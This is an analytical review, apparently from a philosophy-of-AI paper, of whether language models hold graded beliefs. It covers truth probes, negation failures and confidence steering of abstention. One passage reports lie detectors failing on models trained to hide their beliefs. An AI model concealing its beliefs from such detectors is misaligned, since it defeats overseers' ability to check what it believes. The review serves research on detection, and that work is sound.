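To train a probe, researchers collect statements whose truth isn't in dispute, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each statement through the language model and record the activations for its last word at a chosen layer. Information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so only the last word's activations can reflect the whole statement. The probe receives these activations without the text. The simplest kind computes

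$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Researchers call the direction that $w$ picks out among the activations a truth direction.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained more elaborate probes on OPT 6.7b, an early language model from Facebook. Their 6,084 statements covered six subjects. They tested each probe on a subject it hadn't seen in training, and accuracy was generally high. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on the larger LLaMA 30b and got accuracies of 69% to 88% on the same six subjects.

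Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on statements containing "not". Probes trained without negations classified only 37% to 41% of negated science facts correctly, when guessing would get about half right. A probe would do this badly if it had learned that "earth" and "orbit the sun" go together, because it would give a high score to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They added the positive versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements about companies, but accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%.

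In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that trains a probe without labels, using pairs of a statement and its negation, to give outputs that add up to 1 and are far apart. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, these probes were right 50% to 57% of the time, and had usually learned only to detect which sentence contained "not". Requiring outputs to add up to 1 can't isolate truth in any case, because the probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

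### What later work has changed

Whether a probe handles negation now seems to depend on the layer and the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts at each layer. Probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind but ranked false negated statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. Levinstein and Herrmann had tested only three layers near the end of their model, so they may have missed layers where probes handle negation better.

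Truth directions can also generalise to statements joined by "and" or "or". *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on plain and negated statements, then tested them on 14 new datasets that included such combinations. The probes generalised in both models tested, though in Gemma-2-9B only a probe designed to account for negation gave steady results.

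*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that whether a probe handles negation correctly depends more on the language model than on the probe itself. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives this some support. In the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the paper found a direction that separated true from false in simple statements about cities. This direction encoded whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of whether the statement contained "not". After the models were fine-tuned on sample replies, probes trained in the same way ranked true negated statements above false ones.

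The failures of 2023 are therefore weak evidence that current chatbots lack representations of truth. But better results on negation don't show that a probe has found truth. Researchers can label only settled facts, and a probe for what most Westerners believe would do nearly as well on those.

### Whether the model uses the signal

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but her forecasts aren't his opinions, and he still invests according to his own. Levinstein and Herrmann also cite the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property such as truth. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong.

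Decoding a signal establishes only the first condition. *Represented but misread* describes two base models in which probes could recover the truth of every negated statement. OLMo 2's answers reflected that information only weakly, and Apertus's answers tended to contradict it.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tested whether two very small models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, use the signals that truthfulness and toxicity probes detect. It did this by removing parts of the models. Removing parts that contributed only to the probe's score mostly left the output unchanged, while removing parts that contributed only to the output changed it every time. Some parts contributed to both, and removing those changed the output in 17% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and the property. So the signal a probe detects can affect the output, but a high probe score doesn't show how much.

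In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models that had learned to hide their beliefs. He checked the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations had worked better in more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but they did much worse on the 13 trained models. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

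### The desire objection

Keeling and Street worry that a probe may be detecting desires that happen to track the truth. That worry would remain even if a model used its truth signal.

Something similar could arise in chatbots. Developers train them on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer accurate replies, so a chatbot might develop a state that draws it towards sentences people would like to read. On a list of true and false sentences about settled facts, this state would be strongest for the true ones, and it would influence what the chatbot wrote.

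To rule out such alternatives, researchers need cases in which truth is separated from the things that usually go with it. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of the replies. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. High accuracy on ordinary facts is therefore weak evidence about which state a probe detects. The failures don't show that the probes had found a desire, though, and if personas can have credences, a probe that follows the conspiracy theorist's view may be detecting a credence correctly.

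A more direct test would vary how welcome a diagnosis is while keeping the medical evidence the same. For example, in one version of a case the hospital could receive a grant if the patient has kidney disease, and in another it could have to pay a fine. A belief-like state should have about the same value in both versions, but a state that reflected how welcome the diagnosis was should be higher in the first.

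### Whether the signal comes in degrees

Keeling and Street also point out that a belief-like signal might be all-or-nothing even if a probe reading it returns 0.75. Suppose a model marks each statement as either true or false, but other processing blurs the mark. If three-quarters of the training statements with a certain blurred pattern were true, a well-trained probe will return 0.75 for that pattern. The number then describes how well the probe can predict the label.

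Burns and colleagues' method can't measure degrees either. If the probe gives $p^+$ to a statement and $p^-$ to its negation, the penalty in training is

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1, regardless of any uncertainty in the model.

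Levinstein and Herrmann suggest training probes on chances instead. A prompt might describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and the probe's correct output for "The ball drawn is purple" would be 0.4. A probe could succeed at this by reading the proportion of purple balls from the prompt, so researchers would also need to test it on uncertain claims for which the prompt gives no numbers.

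### Confidence and the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) comes closer to finding a graded state that the model uses. It tests whether models use confidence, defined as an internal estimate of the probability that a decision is correct, to decide when not to answer.

The main experiments tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time. None of the four tested models is among the strongest of 2026, and the researchers prompted them to give only a number, with no reasoning.

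In phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four answers. The researchers calculated a "calibrated confidence" by taking the output probability of the chosen answer and rescaling it, using 1,000 other questions, to match the model's accuracy more closely. They also measured "verbal confidence" by showing each model its own answer and having it rate on a ten-step scale the chance that the answer was correct.

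Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though in fact they all had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in phase 1. The researchers modelled the probability of abstaining as

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}$$

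where $C$ is the calibrated confidence from phase 1 and $D$ is the share of 20 other GPT-4o runs that got the question right. For GPT-4o, an increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The effect of confidence was about ten times that of the question's difficulty, its wording or how closely Wikipedia articles matched it.

Even so, confidence left most of GPT-4o's behaviour unexplained. A regression on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate and 1 is a perfect fit. The confidence at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain is also uncertain. Kumaran and colleagues put it at about 77%, but their published coefficients for confidence alone imply about 56%.

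Verbal confidence improved the predictions in all four models, although it was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is some evidence that the ratings are not mere imitation, since they correlate with a decision the models make in a separate prompt. The result also fits Harding's condition that a representation can be wrong.

### Steering the signal

To test whether confidence causes abstention or only predicts it, the researchers altered Gemma's activations in phase 3. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in phase 2, half with a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, and half with a small gap. They averaged the activations for each half and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector. They then added or subtracted a scaled version of this vector while Gemma processed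 500 other questions.

Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering, as one would expect if steering towards high confidence made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

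A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the vector's effect came through each of two routes. One was a shift in confidence, measured as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The other was a change of policy, meaning that Gemma became more or less willing to abstain at the same level of confidence. The confidence route accounted for 67.1% of the total effect and the policy route for 26.2%. On the scale of the analysis, the confidence route (−0.55), the policy route (−0.22) and a remaining direct effect (−0.32) add up to −1.09, while the total effect was −0.82. The sums differ because the formula for abstention is nonlinear, so the percentages can't be read as shares of a whole.

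The 67% figure is also weaker evidence for an internal state than it seems. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The confidence route is measured by how steering changed the gap between the probability of abstaining and the probabilities of the answers. Most of the effect was therefore almost certain to be attributed to this route, whether the vector altered Gemma's confidence or pushed it towards answering. The researchers had also used the same gap to construct the vector.

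Other results support the confidence interpretation. Activations from phase 1, when Gemma could not abstain, contained information about both calibrated and verbal confidence. They also helped predict which questions Gemma would decline in phase 2, even after the researchers controlled for both measures. A better causal test would be to construct the vector from those phase 1 activations and see whether it still changed abstention in phase 2.

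### Following an instructed threshold

In phase 4 the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Both the threshold and the confidence from phase 1 affected abstention in all four models, but the models didn't follow the rule exactly. A model that followed it exactly, with a calibrated confidence of 80%, would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passed 80%. DeepSeek was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 76%, Qwen at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%.

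The original instruction had almost no effect on Gemma until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Paraphrasing is a reasonable way to get a model to attempt a task, but Gemma's use of its confidence depended heavily on the wording.

### Confidence in an answer and credence in a proposition

Kumaran and colleagues study a model's confidence that its own answer is right, whereas credence attributions usually concern claims about the world, for example that Michael Sugeno received the award. When a model answers "Sugeno", its answer is correct if and only if Sugeno received the award, so a model with a credence of 0.75 in one claim should have the same credence in the other.

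A system could still have the first kind of confidence without the second. A quiz contestant may be confident in her answer because she knows she gets most sports questions right, without weighing the evidence for any particular name. In Gemma the signal appeared only after the model had processed the possible answers, so it wasn't just a judgement about the type of question. But it might have reflected how clearly one option stood out, which needn't involve the proposition that Sugeno won.

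The steering vector is even less specific. The researchers used the same vector for every question and built it from examples chosen so that no option number dominated. On every question, adding it seems to make Gemma more likely to commit to whichever answer is ahead. Changing a credence about Sugeno would require making the model more confident that he won without changing its views on other awards.

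### How the evidence meets the conditions

The table applies the six conditions for a mentalist credence to both lines of research.

| Condition | Truth probes | Kumaran and colleagues | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It concerns a proposition | Partly met, since some probes handle "not", "and" and "or" | Untested, because the signal concerns the model's own answer | Read the state for every possible answer and its negation, including answers the model rejects |
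| It comes in degrees | Untested, because the labels are only "true" and "false" | Partly met, since abstention falls gradually as confidence rises | Vary the chances in urn problems, then apply the same probe to uncertain facts |
| It is belief-like | Untested, and the persona results give reason for doubt | Untested, because steering may change only the willingness to answer | Make the proposition more welcome without adding evidence |
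| It responds to evidence | Untested | Untested, because the researchers didn't vary the evidence | Add relevant and irrelevant facts to the prompt and track the state |
| It is stable across wordings | Mixed, depending on the layer and the model | Untested for the state, but Gemma's use of it varied with the wording | Compare the state across paraphrases of one claim |
| It guides action | Mixed, and weak in some small models | Partly met for abstention, in one model | Alter the state and check tasks that played no part in finding it |

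A mentalist needs one state that meets all six conditions. The best entries from each row describe different states, so it would be a mistake to combine them. The truth probes find information about propositions, but nobody has shown that this information comes in degrees, and the models don't always use it. The steering experiment changes a graded state that affects behaviour, but that state isn't clearly connected to any particular proposition.

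The kidney disease cases from the behavioural research would be a good place to look for a credence inside a model. Researchers could search an open model for a state that predicts how likely it thinks each patient is to have the disease, then increase the value of that state for one patient. If the state is a credence, the model should state a higher probability for that patient, become more likely to recommend screening, and accept worse odds on a bet that the patient has the disease, while its answers about other patients stay the same. If only the stated probability changed, the researchers would have found part of the mechanism for reporting numbers.
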